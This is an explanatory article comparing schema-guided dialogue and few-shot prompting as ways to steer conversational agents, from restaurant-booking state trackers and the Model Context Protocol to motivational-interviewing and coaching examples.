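# Schema-guided dialogue and few-shot prompting as ways to steer conversational agents

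## What it means to steer a conversation, and what the two methods were built for

Schema-guided dialogue and few-shot prompting are two ways to steer a conversational agent, a program that talks with people in ordinary language over several turns. Steering an agent means making its replies follow a course, role or method that its designer has chosen. In schema-guided dialogue, the designer writes a schema, a structured description of a service or conversation, which the system uses to decide what to track and what to say next. In few-shot prompting, the designer puts a few worked examples into a language model's input, and the model continues in the same manner. Schema-guided dialogue grew out of booking and customer-service assistants, and few-shot prompting grew out of short language tasks such as translation. Designers now use both for counselling, coaching, role-play and casual talk,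 but it is not obvious that the methods should carry over to these uses.

### Booking a table and talking about drinking

An agent that finds and books restaurant tables has a fairly well-defined job. *Frame-Based Dialogue Systems* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) reproduces a conversation in which a user asks for a cheaper restaurant, the system asks what kind and where, and the user answers Thai food, somewhere downtown. The intent is what the user wants done, here finding a restaurant. Price, food and area are slots, the pieces of information the system must fill in. After the user's second remark, the system has recorded "cheap", "Thai" and "centre", and this running record is the dialogue state. *Fine-Tuning BERT for Schema-Guided Zero-Shot Dialogue State Tracking* (Ruan, Ling and colleagues, 2020) describes it as a summary of the entire conversation up to the current turn, which the system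 uses to choose its next action.

The rule or model that makes this choice is the dialogue policy. According to Jurafsky and Martin, the policy in early commercial systems was simply to ask questions until all the slots were full, query a database and report back. A better policy also determines when the system should check that it has understood the user. For example, a travel agent that asks "When do you want to travel to Shanghai?" confirms the city while asking for the date.

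All of this is task-oriented dialogue, conversation meant to complete a defined task. It has an end, and anyone can check afterwards whether the task was done correctly, for example whether the right restaurant table was booked for the right time.

Suppose the agent's job is to help somebody think about drinking less. The user says he drinks more than he would like, but a few beers are the only way he relaxes. An agent that works like a booking assistant would take the intent to be "drink less" and offer advice. Miller and Rollnick (2013), in *Conversations about Change*, explain why this tends to backfire. Most people who need to make a change are ambivalent and already hold arguments both for and against it. If a helper argues for one side ("You have a serious drinking problem and you need to quit"), the person is likely to argue for the other ("No I don't"). People also tend to believe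 what they hear themselves say, so arguing back makes the person more inclined to drink.

In response, Miller and Rollnick developed motivational interviewing, in which the counsellor draws out the person's own reasons for change instead of supplying them. SAMHSA's *Motivational Interviewing as a Counseling Style* (2019), the US government's guideline for addiction counsellors, lists the method's core skills as open questions, affirmations, reflective listening (saying back what the client seems to mean) and summaries.

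A designer could still write slots for this conversation, such as drinks per week, earlier attempts to cut down, and reasons for wanting to. But filling them all would not show that the conversation had done any good, and what mattered most to this man might have no slot. Zeng and Nakano (2025), in *Schema-Guided Response Generation using Multi-Frame Dialogue State for Motivational Interviewing Systems*, write that negotiation and emotional support have explicit goals, but what the system needs to elicit varies from user to user, so nobody can define it in advance. An open-ended conversation, then, can have a purpose, but it has no fixed list of facts to collect and no single test of completion.

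*Challenges in Building Intelligent Open-domain Dialog Systems* (Huang, Zhu and Gao, 2019) makes a similar distinction from an engineering perspective. A ticket-booking bot has an easy target, which is to get the necessary information in as few turns as possible. For open-domain agents, the paper names long-term user engagement as the target, which an agent can pursue in many ways, from entertaining people to comforting them. Engagement seems a poor target for an agent that talks about drinking, since a good outcome may be that the person stops needing it. But its designer has the same problem as the designer of an open-domain agent, because neither can judge the last reply simply by counting turns or facts.

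A developer who builds either agent on a current language model also has two more familiar tools, the system prompt and fine-tuning. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions placed before the conversation. In *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised language models, the prompt for the control group's chatbot gives it a role (an AI assistant), a goal (help the user explore an assigned topic and work towards a clear outcome) and rules of style, such as keeping replies short, avoiding emojis and not asking a question in every turn unless the conversation needs one. Fine-tuning is further training that changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Schemas and examples can both go into a prompt, and much of their appeal is that the developer doesn't have to fine-tune the model for every new use.

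### The problems the two methods were meant to solve

Schema-guided dialogue was developed to make virtual assistants, such as Google Assistant, easier to maintain as they connect to a large and growing number of services. Many of these services do nearly the same thing through different interfaces. Rastogi, Zang and colleagues (2019) point out in *Towards Scalable Multi-Domain Conversational Agents* that the public datasets of the time assumed one fixed interface per domain, and that models built on a fixed list of slots needed retraining on newly annotated dialogues whenever a service added an intent or a slot. Schlapbach (2026) calls this the "ontology bottleneck" in *The Convergence of Schema-Guided Dialogue Systems and the Model Context Protocol*. An ontology is the full list of domains, intents and slots that a system can handle.

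One option is a single master schema that covers every service. In their post *Introducing the Schema-Guided Dialogue Dataset for Conversational Assistants*, Rastogi and Khaitan (2019) reject this because a master schema is hard to write for all possible cases, makes it harder for small services to join, and adds to the upkeep. Real services also differ in their slots. One flight service may have a slot for the number of stops, while another has only a yes-or-no slot for direct flights. The Google team proposed that each service supply its own schema, with its intents and slots described in plain language. A single model would read whichever schema applies, so that a developer could add a service by describing it.

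"Without new training data" means without dialogues from the new service. The original model had still learned from over 16,000 annotated dialogues with 26 other services, and *Building Task Bots with Self-learning for Enhanced Adaptability, Extensibility, and Factuality* (2025) notes more broadly that effective transfer of this kind has depended on extensive fine-tuning with annotated dialogues from several source domains. Developers can now also skip that fine-tuning by putting the schema in a large language model's prompt. Schlapbach sees the same idea in the Model Context Protocol, a standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024 for connecting language models to outside tools. He treats a tool as equivalent to an intent, and its required parameters as required slots.

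Few-shot prompting addressed a different problem, the reliance on fine-tuning. By 2020, the usual way to get a language model to do a task well was to fine-tune it on thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) objected that such data is hard to collect for many useful tasks, such as critiquing a short story, that a large model trained on a narrow dataset can learn accidental patterns in it, and that people can usually manage a new language task after a brief instruction or a couple of demonstrations. The OpenAI team therefore tested whether GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, could do the same from examples in its input, typically 10 to 100, with no change to the weights.

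Each of their examples paired a context with its completion, such as an English sentence with its French translation. The prompt gave several of these examples, then one last context for the model to complete. An example conversation has to convey more than an example translation because the other person replies. It has to show when to ask, when to hold off, and what to do if the other person objects. *Retcon* (Kogan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents a version of few-shot prompting designed for conversation, with the aim of controlling a model's behaviour at each turn.

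Both literatures use "zero-shot" broadly to mean working on a new task or service from a description alone, but the amount of preparation differs. Brown and colleagues use it for a model that is given an instruction with no demonstrations and has not been fine-tuned for the task. In work on schema-guided dialogue, the model has often been trained extensively on other services, and only the test service is new.

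### What "steering" can refer to

Researchers use words like "control" in quite different senses. *Ontology-Driven Control of Conversational Agents with a Use-Case for Job Interview Practice* (2026), for instance, defines a conversation strategy broadly enough to include topic, style and tone. Two studies can both report good control but have measured different things, so it helps to distinguish four senses.

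In *CantTalkAboutThis*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and colleagues (2024) call staying on topic "topic-following". The designer's instructions set out what the agent should discuss, and when the user strays, the agent should either decline or lead the conversation back. In one of their examples, a booking agent has just given a flight number when the user asks how to get a pilot's licence. That question is clearly off topic. It is harder to judge when a man who came to talk about his drinking starts talking about a quarrel with his brother, which may be a digression or may be the reason he drinks.

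Some conversations have to happen in a certain order. *Schema-Guided Paradigm for Zero-Shot Dialog* (Mehri and Eskenazi, 2021) extended the schema to include a dialogue policy that sets this order, in the form of a graph linking what the user has just said to what the system should do next. In the paper's bank-balance task, the system must ask for an account number and PIN before it reveals anything, and must ask backup security questions if the user has forgotten either.

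**Keeping a role.** An agent that says it is a boy and, a moment later, a girl lacks what Huang and colleagues call persona consistency. *The Open-domain Paradox for Chatbots* (Skantze and Doğruöz, 2023) describes a more demanding measure, role consistency, which is whether an agent behaves as someone in that role would in real life. A simulated patient could give her age and diagnosis consistently but still fail this measure by talking like a nurse.

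**Using a method.** Here the designer wants the agent to apply a professional technique such as motivational interviewing. Miller and Rollnick place motivational interviewing between directing, where the helper tells people what to do, and following, where the helper mostly listens. Parts of the technique are easy to count. SAMHSA advises counsellors to follow one open question with two or more reflections, and a researcher can label each reply by strategy (question, reflection, advice) and count the labels. These counts don't measure how good a reflection is, which depends on a guess about what the client means. SAMHSA suggests answering a client who says he drinks because he is lonely with "You drink because it is hard for you to make friends." That guess could be wrong, and the counsellor has to notice if it is.

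Success in one sense implies little about the others. For example, an agent could lecture the user for twenty turns while talking only about alcohol, using a counsellor's voice and following the prescribed order.

### How far from the original use

The other question about any result is how far the test was from what the method was built for. The nearest case is a new service of the same kind. For example, a model trained on one restaurant service has to handle another with different slot names and different rules about what information it needs before it can search. Rastogi and colleagues mainly had this case in mind, and their test data included services that were not in the training data (unseen services).

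A new kind of task is a further step away from what a model has seen in training. Mehri and Eskenazi tested two versions of this problem on a dataset that spans 24 tasks in 13 domains. In task transfer, they held back one task from training, so a model might be tested on restaurant reservations after training on restaurant searches. In domain transfer, they held back everything to do with restaurants. Both versions remain task-oriented dialogue. They also used only conversations in which users cooperated and finished the task, leaving out those in which users changed the subject or chatted, which limits what the tests can show about ordinary conversation.

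Open-ended conversation is the furthest of the three. Skantze and Doğruöz observe that "open-domain" can mean any topic or any kind of activity. Telling a friend about a trip to Paris, asking what to see there and planning the trip together share a topic but are different activities. They cite a study of 48 students' conversation diaries that identified 39 kinds of talk, from gossip and joking around to breaking bad news. An agent that can discuss any topic may still only make small talk. They also argue that telling testers to "just chat about anything" narrows the conversations, so a study with that instruction probably tests a smaller range of conversation than it appears to.

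Schemas were built for booking conversations. Few-shot prompting started with single questions and single answers, so a booking conversation is already somewhat removed from its original use.

### The kinds of evidence

Benchmarks compare a system's output with recorded correct answers. A common measure is joint goal accuracy, the share of turns at which every slot in the dialogue state is right. Benchmarks suit new services and tasks, where a correct answer exists. They usually cannot show how the system's replies would have changed a conversation, because the recorded dialogue continues the same way whatever the system does.

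For open-ended talk, researchers often give a system part of a real conversation and judge its next reply by comparing it with what a human said or by asking raters. This can measure tone, topic and choice of strategy, one reply at a time. To test whether an agent stays on course over a whole conversation, they can use a simulated user, a language model that plays the human side. Simulation is cheap and repeatable, but the simulated user may be too easy to persuade. For example, a simulated drinker who gives up his objections too readily will make any counsellor look better than it is. Experiments with people can measure whether users feel understood and, if the researchers follow them for long enough, whether they change their behaviour.

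Two other sources of evidence are less controlled. One is a virtual cancer patient whose developers moved it from hand-written schemas to a language model, which allows a comparison of approaches within one long-running project. The other is reports from services in use and the people who design them, which can reveal failures that no experimenter thought to test for. These reports rarely include a comparison group, so they are weak evidence that a schema or a set of examples caused a good outcome.

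## How schema-guided dialogue works

The usual format for a schema comes from the Schema-Guided Dialogue dataset, the collection of annotated conversations that Rastogi and colleagues released with their proposal. Each schema contains a short description of one service and lists its intents and slots. The dataset has 45 services in 20 domains, and researchers still test new systems on it, as in *DarwinTOD* (2026).

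### What a schema contains

A schema for a restaurant service, simplified and with invented names, could look like this:

```
Service: Restaurants
  "Find restaurants and reserve tables"

Intent: FindRestaurant
  "Search for a restaurant by city and type of food"
  Transactional: no
  Required slots: city, cuisine
  Optional slots: price_range (default: any)

Intent: ReserveTable
  "Reserve a table at a restaurant"
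  Transactional: yes
  Required slots: restaurant_name, city, time
  Optional slots: date (default: today), party_size (default: 2)

Slots
  city             "City where the restaurant is"        free
  cuisine          "Type of food the restaurant serves"  free
  price_range      "How expensive the restaurant is"     closed: cheap, moderate, expensive
  restaurant_name  "Name of the restaurant"              free
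  time             "Time of the reservation"             free
  date             "Date of the reservation"             free
  party_size       "Number of people"                    closed: 1 to 6
```

The model has to connect the phrases in quotation marks with what the user types. The system can call the service for an intent only once it has a value for every required slot. Optional slots have default values, which the user can override. "Transactional" marks an intent that changes something, such as a booking or a payment, and Schlapbach notes that the system has to get the user's confirmation before carrying it out.

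A closed slot, called "categorical" in the dataset, comes with a full list of its values. A free slot has no list, because nobody could list every date or keep a list of film titles up to date. Services can also use different values for the same thing, such as "male" and "female" in one and "M" and "F" in another.

The schema doesn't fix the order or wording of the system's questions. The only policy it implies is that the system must get a value for each required slot before it calls the service.

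### One booking in three turns

Rastogi and colleagues give an example conversation in which a user looks for a film near San Francisco airport, decides on *Citizen Kane*, and then wants dinner in the same area. At each turn, the model receives the schema and the latest remarks, and the system updates its record before it acts. With the schema above, the record would develop as follows over three of the turns.

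| Turn | Latest remarks in the model's input | Dialogue state afterwards | Next action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The system has asked what kind of food; the user wants Punjabi food at moderate prices | Intent: FindRestaurant. City: San Francisco. Cuisine: Punjabi. Price range: moderate | Search, then offer a restaurant called August 1 Five |
| 2 | The system has asked if there is anything else; the user wants a table at the restaurant it found | Intent: ReserveTable. Restaurant: August 1 Five. City: San Francisco. Date: March 2 | Ask what time |
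| 3 | The system has asked what time; the user wants about 5:30 pm | As before, with time: 5:30 pm and party size: 2 | Read the details back and ask for confirmation |

A simple dialogue policy would produce the last column. If a required slot is empty, the system asks for it. Once all the required slots are full, the system reads the details back if the intent is transactional and calls the service if it isn't. The schema doesn't include this policy, and the model that Rastogi and colleagues built has no policy either, since it only predicts the dialogue state.

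The values "Punjabi" and "5:30" are the user's own words. The date comes from the March 2 film showing the user had already chosen. The party size of two may be a default, since nobody mentions it until the system reads the booking back.

### Matching remarks to descriptions

The earliest systems of this kind used BERT, a Google language model that converts text into vectors, which are lists of numbers representing its meaning. Rastogi and colleagues first ran BERT on the schema. They got one vector for each slot from the descriptions of the service and the slot, and did the same for each intent and each closed value. They then ran BERT on the user's latest remark together with the system remark before it, which gave one vector, *u*, for the pair and one for each word or part of a word.

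A small network *F* then takes *u* and the vector of a slot, *s*, and computes a score *F(u, s)*. The weights of *F* are the same for every slot of every service, so a new slot needs a new description but no new weights. For each slot, the model first predicts whether the user has said nothing new about it, doesn't care, or has given a value. If the user has given a value for a closed slot, the model scores every listed value and picks the highest. For a free slot, it scores each word in the text as the possible start and the possible end of the value, then picks the stretch whose start and end scores have the highest sum. At turn 1, it should choose "moderate" from a list and copy "Punjabi" from the sentence. The model predicts only what has changed, and the system adds the changes to the earlier state.

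This approach has trouble with the date at turn 2 because the model sees only the last two remarks, and neither contains March 2. Ruan and colleagues added separate modules that decide whether to copy a value from an earlier system offer or from another service's record. In one of their examples, a user who has just reserved a rental car in New York asks for a bus "to get there", and the system copies the city into the bus request. If there are several candidates, it takes the most recent. Ruan and colleagues also put the remark and the slot description into BERT together, so that each can affect how the model represents the other. Rastogi and colleagues had encoded the two separately and compared the results.

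In both systems, the dialogue state can contain only slots that the schema defines and, for slots with a closed list of values, only values on that list. Recognising what the user means is left to the model and depends on its training. Even closed lists can cause errors when the values are similar. Rastogi and colleagues found that their model had difficulty distinguishing "Psychologist" from "Psychiatrist".

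### Writing the whole schema before the conversation

Zhao, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Description-Driven Task-Oriented Dialog Modeling*, did away with the separate comparisons. Their system, D3ST, uses T5, a model that takes in one text and produces another. The input is a single string with the descriptions of all the slots, then those of the intents, then the entire conversation. For part of the restaurant schema it would begin like this:

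```
0: type of food the restaurant serves  1: how expensive the restaurant is
1a) cheap 1b) moderate 1c) expensive  2: city where the restaurant is
i0: search for a restaurant  i1: reserve a table
```

After turn 1, leaving out the markers that separate the parts, the model should produce:

```
0: punjabi  1: 1b  2: san francisco  i0
```

The output uses numbers where older systems used names, and the researchers shuffled the numbers for every training example. Slot 0 might be the food in one example and the price in the next, so the model has to use the description instead of memorising that 0 means food. For the same reason, the researchers replaced labels such as "hotel-internet" with phrases such as "whether the hotel has internet". When they used scrambled letters as descriptions, accuracy on unfamiliar services fell sharply.

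D3ST's input also includes the whole conversation, so it can find March 2 in the discussion of the film without a copying module. In one pass, it fills in the slots the user has specified and omits the rest.

The drawback is that the schema makes the input longer at every turn. Zhao and colleagues normally allowed 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words) but had to double this for a dataset where the input included the slots of every domain. On three of the four versions of that dataset, their mid-sized model did slightly better with short names than with full descriptions, and they suspect this was because the descriptions made the input longer.

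A designer who uses D3ST steers the agent through the wording of the schema's descriptions. A clearer description of a slot changes what the model records, without retraining. The schema still does not specify what the agent does next.

### Moving the policy out of the model

Mehri and Eskenazi argue that dialogue models fail on new tasks mainly because they lack a policy for them, meaning the order of steps to follow. A model that learns to reply from recorded conversations also learns the order of steps in those conversations, but this training doesn't provide the order for a task it hasn't seen. Their schema graph gives the model that order as an input.

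Each user remark in the graph is a node with a sample sentence, and each leads to exactly one system action. Results from a database have nodes too. The model compares the words of the conversation so far with the words of each node and its preceding system remark, and gives each node *i* a probability *pᵢ*. The probability of an action *a* is then the sum over the nodes that lead to it:

*P(a) = Σ pᵢ, for all nodes i whose next action is a*

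In one bank example, the system asks for an account number, and the user has forgotten both the number and the PIN. The usual next step would be to ask for the PIN. But the user's reply is closest to a node containing a sample sentence in which the user doesn't know the account number, and that node leads to a backup question about date of birth. The model correctly chose this question without any training on banking. Another model, which used an older graph containing mostly system actions, replied that it could not authenticate the user.

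The graph determines the action for each kind of remark, and the model only has to recognise the remark. Mehri took between 15 and 45 minutes to write a graph. But an incomplete or ambiguous graph will produce wrong actions however good the model is. If the bank's customer says her card has been stolen and no node resembles this, the probabilities still have to add up to one over the existing nodes, so the system will take some action meant for a different remark.

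Graphs are also awkward for rules with conditions or repetition. Mehri and Eskenazi mention a search that continues until it finds the cheapest flight, and a quiz in which the reply depends on whether the answer was right. *ANYTOD* (Zhao, Cao and colleagues, 2023) lets the designer write the policy as a program, which can handle both.

In their system, AnyTOD, the designer first lists the slots and the actions available to the user and the system, each with a short description. A language model reads these lists and the conversation, as in D3ST, and outputs the dialogue state and a numbered history of each side's actions. The program then applies the designer's rules to this output. In the paper's example, a user wants to fly to Dubai on Emirates but hasn't given a departure city. Under one rule the program recommends asking for the city, and under another it recommends searching for flights.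 The language model receives these recommendations as text, selects an action and writes the reply, in this case asking where the user is flying from.

The model may also choose an action that the program did not recommend. Zhao and colleagues allowed this because the people in their training conversations often departed from the official policy. The model still seems to rely heavily on the program. When the researchers gave it deliberately bad recommendations on unfamiliar domains, its score for choosing the right action fell by roughly half. They also write that AnyTOD is guaranteed to behave predictably and safely, which is hard to reconcile with a model that can overrule the policy. Designers can be sure only that the action will come from a list they wrote.

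### Prompting a model without training it

All the systems so far needed training on annotated conversations, even if none came from the new service. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *SGP-TOD*, used a large language model as it was and put the schema in its prompt. Each turn takes four steps, which the paper writes as:

*b = LLM(h, BI)*
*c = DB(b)*
*a = LLM(h, b, c, PS)*
*r = LLM(h, b, c, a, PS)*

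Here *h* is the conversation so far. The "belief instructions", *BI*, list the slots with their possible values or a few sample values. The language model uses these to write the dialogue state, *b*, as a database query. The database returns a result, *c*. The "policy skeleton", *PS*, then guides the model in choosing an action, *a*, and writing a reply, *r*.

In one example, a user wants a moderately priced restaurant in the south of town that serves modern European food. The model turns this request into a database query, which returns one match. The policy skeleton contains a sample turn in which a user specifies a type of food, a price range and an area, and the system recommends a restaurant and repeats those details. The model follows this pattern and leaves a placeholder for the restaurant's name, which ordinary software fills in afterwards.

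A skeleton has about 10 to 20 sample turns, and the designer changes the agent's behaviour by editing them. Zhang and colleagues added four turns to extend a restaurant agent to signature dishes and deliveries. They call the method "zero-shot" because the prompt contains no recorded conversation from the target task, though it includes an example from another task to show the format. A policy written as sample turns is fairly close to few-shot prompting. The main difference is that the designer writes the turns to cover the policy, whereas examples taken from recorded conversations cover only what came up in them.

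This takes much less work than annotating data, but it also gives the designer less control over the agent. AnyTOD runs its program, so the rules produce a recommendation whether or not the model interprets them correctly. In SGP-TOD, the policy is only text in the prompt, and the model must identify which sample turn applies and follow it.

### Schemas as functions

By 2024, developers had begun to train chat models in function calling, in which a model outputs a structured request for software to carry out. In *Large Language Models as Zero-shot Dialogue State Tracker through Function Calling*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) noticed that such a request closely resembles a dialogue state. In their system, FnCTOD, a domain such as hotels becomes a function, and its slots become the arguments, the pieces of information that the function takes. The system prompt specifies each function in JSON,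 a common format for structured data. The hotel function, for instance, has an argument for price range with the possible values "expensive", "cheap" and "moderate".

The model writes a function call before every reply. When a user asks about museums in Cambridge, the model calls the function for attractions with the type "museum". When the user narrows the search to the town centre, it calls the function again with both the type and the area. The latest call therefore contains everything the user has asked for in that domain, so the system doesn't need a separate tracker.

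To deal with the length of the schema, Li and colleagues split each function call into two stages. The model first picks a function from brief descriptions of them all, and the prompt then includes the full specification of only that function. For open models with no training in function calling, they added a few sample conversations because nothing else ensured that the calls would be formatted correctly. They also fine-tuned one model on 7,200 conversations, training it on the calls but not the replies.

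The schema here controls the names of the functions and arguments and, if the model follows the schema, the permitted values. It contains no policy, so once the call is written, the chat model's output determines whether the agent asks a question, makes a suggestion or changes the subject. FnCTOD therefore gives the designer less control over the conversation than SGP-TOD or AnyTOD, although the industry later adopted this pattern for tools.

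### The Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol, the standard for connecting language models to outside tools, lets a company describe its service once so that any compatible application can use it. The Google team had wanted the same for virtual assistants, and the protocol now does it on a large scale. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the protocol's developer kits, four times as many as at the start of the year.

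A tool definition has a name, a description in ordinary language and an "input schema", which lists the parameters and their types. Schlapbach claims that this format continues schema-guided dialogue because its fields closely match those of a service schema. He also argues that both formats depend on the discovery that a model needs to be told when and why to use something, as well as what it is called. The history above supports him on this point, since D3ST improved when its developers replaced names with descriptions, which do the same job as tool descriptions. Oddly, the Model Context Protocol makes the description optional, so a developer can publish a tool with little more than a name and a list of parameters.

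Schlapbach derives five principles for writing schemas:

- Give full descriptions, including when to use a tool.
- Mark the actions that change something.
- Document how a tool can fail and what to do then.
- Let the model see a summary first and the details later.
- State which tools depend on others.

The advice about summaries responds to the same length problem that Li and colleagues met. According to Schlapbach, the definitions of a few dozen tools can take up 40 to 50% of a model's input. Loading them on demand saves most of that space but requires two to three times as many calls. He thinks both formats have gaps in how they cover failures and dependencies. For example, a hotel search may need the city from a flight booking, but neither format has a field for this dependency.

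He also overstates slightly when he says that the protocol has no equivalent of the "transactional" flag, since tool definitions can carry optional annotations that hint whether a tool only reads data or may destroy something. But these hints come from whoever wrote the tool, and the Model Context Protocol (2025) specification requires applications to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. An application that must always ask before a payment therefore has to enforce this itself.

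His evidence is mostly the comparison of the two formats, and experience from a system of more than ten agents whose design he leaves for a future paper. The comparison is persuasive, but it doesn't show that the principles make agents more reliable. That would take an experiment comparing agents with and without the principles.

In March 2026 he described the protocol as stateful, meaning that the two sides kept up a session that carried over context from earlier exchanges. That description is already out of date, because the July revision of the Model Context Protocol (2026) removes sessions, according to its list of changes. A server that needs to connect one call with the next must now issue a reference, which the model passes back like any other argument. The protocol therefore has no dialogue state in the sense of the restaurant example, and only the application and its model keep track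 of the conversation.

### Describing tools and setting a policy

A tool definition also has no dialogue policy, which matters more for steering. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes tools as "model-controlled", so the model decides when to use them. Two restaurant agents with identical tool definitions could therefore be quite different to talk to. One might recommend a place as soon as it has a city and a cuisine, while the other first asks about the occasion and suggests nothing until the user has finished describing it.

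A tool description covers what the agent can do and what information this takes, while a policy covers what the agent should do now, given what the person has just said. The two overlap because a required parameter gives the agent a reason to ask for that information. The overlap is large in booking, where most of the conversation is spent collecting parameters, but small in counselling. For example, an agent that helps people drink less might have a tool for logging drinks that requires a number and a date. That definition would not help the agent decide whether to bring up last night's drinks when a user has just started to talk about his divorce.

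A designer could put a policy in the protocol's "prompts", which are reusable templates for instructions and workflows that a server can offer alongside tools. Schlapbach's example is a standard procedure for finding network faults. A counselling procedure could be supplied in the same way, but the model would still be following written instructions and could misread them, as in SGP-TOD.

### A schema for a coaching talk

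The restaurant format can describe a coaching conversation, at least on paper. Here is an attempt for an agent that talks with people about problems at work:

```
Service: WorkCoaching
  "Talk through a problem at work and decide what to do about it"

Intent: ExploreProblem
  "Understand what is troubling the person"
  Required slots: topic
  Optional slots: feeling, reason_to_change, reason_to_stay

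Intent: AgreeNextStep
  "Agree on something the person will do"
  Required slots: goal, next_step
  Optional slots: confidence

Slots
  topic             "What the person wants to talk about"       free
  feeling           "How the person feels about the situation"  free
  reason_to_change  "Why the person would want a change"        free
  reason_to_stay    "Why the person would keep things as is"    free
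  goal              "What the person would like to be different" free
  next_step         "What the person will do, and when"         free
  confidence        "How sure the person is of doing it"        closed: 0 to 10
```

Only one slot has a list of values, and it is probably the least interesting one. Suppose a woman says that her workload is too heavy, and that most mornings she sits in her car for ten minutes before she can go in. To fill the "feeling" slot, the early trackers would have to copy some of her words, but none of her words names a feeling. A current language model could write "dread", which may be right, but that is an interpretation with no database to check it against. A closed list (anxious, angry, sad, bored) would force the system to pick a feeling she never named.

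The rules for updating the state also cause trouble. When a diner changes a booking from 5:30 to 6:00, the new time replaces the old one. But if this woman says she wants to resign and later says she loves her team, both are true, and a coach needs to remember both. The schema's separate slots for reasons to change and reasons to stay are meant to allow for this, but each would have to hold a growing list.

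She also changes topic, from her workload to her manager to her father, who lost his job at her age. The system could overwrite the topic each time and lose the earlier ones, or it could list them all and lose the connection between them, which may be the most important thing she has said. Zeng and Nakano's counselling system keeps several frames, each with its own slots, which helps it track several topics, but somebody still has to decide when a new remark needs a new frame.

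The agent also needs to know when to end the conversation. After a few minutes she says that she supposes she could speak to her manager on Monday, and puts her confidence at six. Every required slot is now full, so the policy that worked for the restaurant would have the agent read the details back and close. But she may have agreed just to be polite, or to get off the subject of her father. The restaurant booking was finished when the service accepted it, and this conversation has no equivalent signal. The same policy would also have rushed her at the start. Because it asks for any required slot that is empty, the agent would have asked for a goal as soon as the conversation moved to the second intent, whether or not she had one.

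A designer could drop the facts and list kinds of remark instead, in the manner of AnyTOD. The user's actions might include "gives a reason to change", "argues against change" and "moves to a new subject". The agent's might be a few strategy labels, such as open question, reflection and summary. A rule could then require a reflection whenever the person argues against change, which is close to what motivational interviewing recommends. These lists can stay short however many topics come up. (The developers of the virtual cancer patient made a related choice and built their schemas from expected events.)

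The wording of replies is harder to control. Zhao and colleagues advise designers to use fixed templates for AnyTOD's replies and don't intend the system for open-ended conversation. A template works for "What time would you like to eat?" because the question is the same for every diner. A reflection for this woman has to refer to the ten minutes in the car, so the model has to write it.

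## How few-shot prompting works

A few-shot prompt for a conversational agent has an instruction, some worked examples and the conversation in progress. The language model samples its reply, *r*, from this distribution:

*P(r | I, (c₁, r₁), …, (cₖ, rₖ), c)*

The prompt contains an instruction *I*, *k* examples *(cᵢ, rᵢ)*, each pairing a context with its reply, and the live conversation *c*. The model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on everything before it, including all the examples. The weights stay the same, so if the designer deletes an example, it stops influencing replies from the next turn.

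### Three coaching examples

Suppose the designer of the work coach writes a one-line instruction ("You are a coach who helps people with problems at work") and adds three examples.

| Context | Reply |
|---|---|
| A nurse says her shifts keep changing and she can't plan anything | "You can never count on your own week. What has that been like?" |
| A teacher says he has begun to dread Sunday evenings | "Work starts before the weekend is over. What do you find yourself thinking about?" |
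| An engineer says his manager rewrites everything he sends | "You put effort in and it comes back unrecognisable. How do you take that?" |

The live conversation is with the woman who sits in her car for ten minutes before she can go in to work. A model might well reply, "It takes you ten minutes to face the building. What happens in those ten minutes?" It could have copied the examples' length (two short sentences), format (no greeting or list), plain tone and type of action (a reflection followed by an open question). The tone especially would be hard to describe in an instruction.

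Twenty minutes later she says she has explained all this and asks what the coach thinks she should do. All three examples come from the start of a conversation, and nobody in them asks for an answer. They show the model how to reflect and ask a question well, but not when to stop, so it may respond with yet another question, which would be maddening.

### What a model gets from examples

Early evidence suggested that examples can help a model even when their labels are random. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave models 16 labelled examples of tasks such as judging whether a text is positive or negative, then replaced the correct labels with random ones. They tested six language models, each with two scoring methods, on up to 26 datasets. Random labels lowered scores by only 0 to 5 percentage points, and examples with random labels still generally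 beat no examples.

Other changes lowered scores more. Replacing the example texts with unrelated ones lowered them by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model had to predict the label directly. The models could already tell a good review from a bad one, and seemed to use the examples mainly to find out what kind of text to expect, which answers were possible and how to lay them out.

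Most of these models had not been trained to follow instructions, and the tasks had short lists of possible answers, which a coaching prompt lacks. The nearest equivalent would be to shuffle the three replies among the three contexts, which would keep their length and tone but leave the reflections mismatched to their contexts.

One explanation, which Min and colleagues trace to theoretical work by Xie and colleagues, is that the model infers which task is meant. If *E* stands for the examples and *h* for a possible task or rule, then

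*P(r | E, c) = Σₕ P(r | c, h) × P(h | E)*

The model behaves as if it weighed each rule by how well it explains the examples. In the coaching case, one rule is "always reflect, then ask". Another is "reflect and ask until the person wants to plan, then help with the plan". Both explain the three examples equally well, so those examples don't shift the odds between them, and ten more from the start of a conversation wouldn't either. An example from late in a conversation could, such as one where the coach answers a request for advice by summing up and offering two options. If that reply has a probability of 1 in 1,000 under the first rule and 1 in 50 under the second, even odds would become 20 to 1 in favour of the second.

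*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) tests a simple version of this idea. The model sees pairs such as a country and a sport, or a company and a person associated with it, and then completes a new pair. One pool of ten examples fits several possible rules, while the other fits only one. Whether the model saw two, four or eight examples, the second pool consistently gave higher accuracy, and its lead generally grew with more examples.

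Even correct examples can mislead a model about the task. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave models 32 examples of film-review sentiment. They edited some to flip the sentiment, such as by changing "I can say" to "I can't say", and corrected the labels to match. When all 32 were edited, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on ordinary reviews fell from 98.2% to 66.0%. Replacing examples with irrelevant facts, such as that the sun rises in the east, did only mild harm. Qiu and colleagues think the model took the reversal to be part of the rule. The largest recent models they tested, from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families, were almost unaffected, so this is mainly a problem for small or older models.

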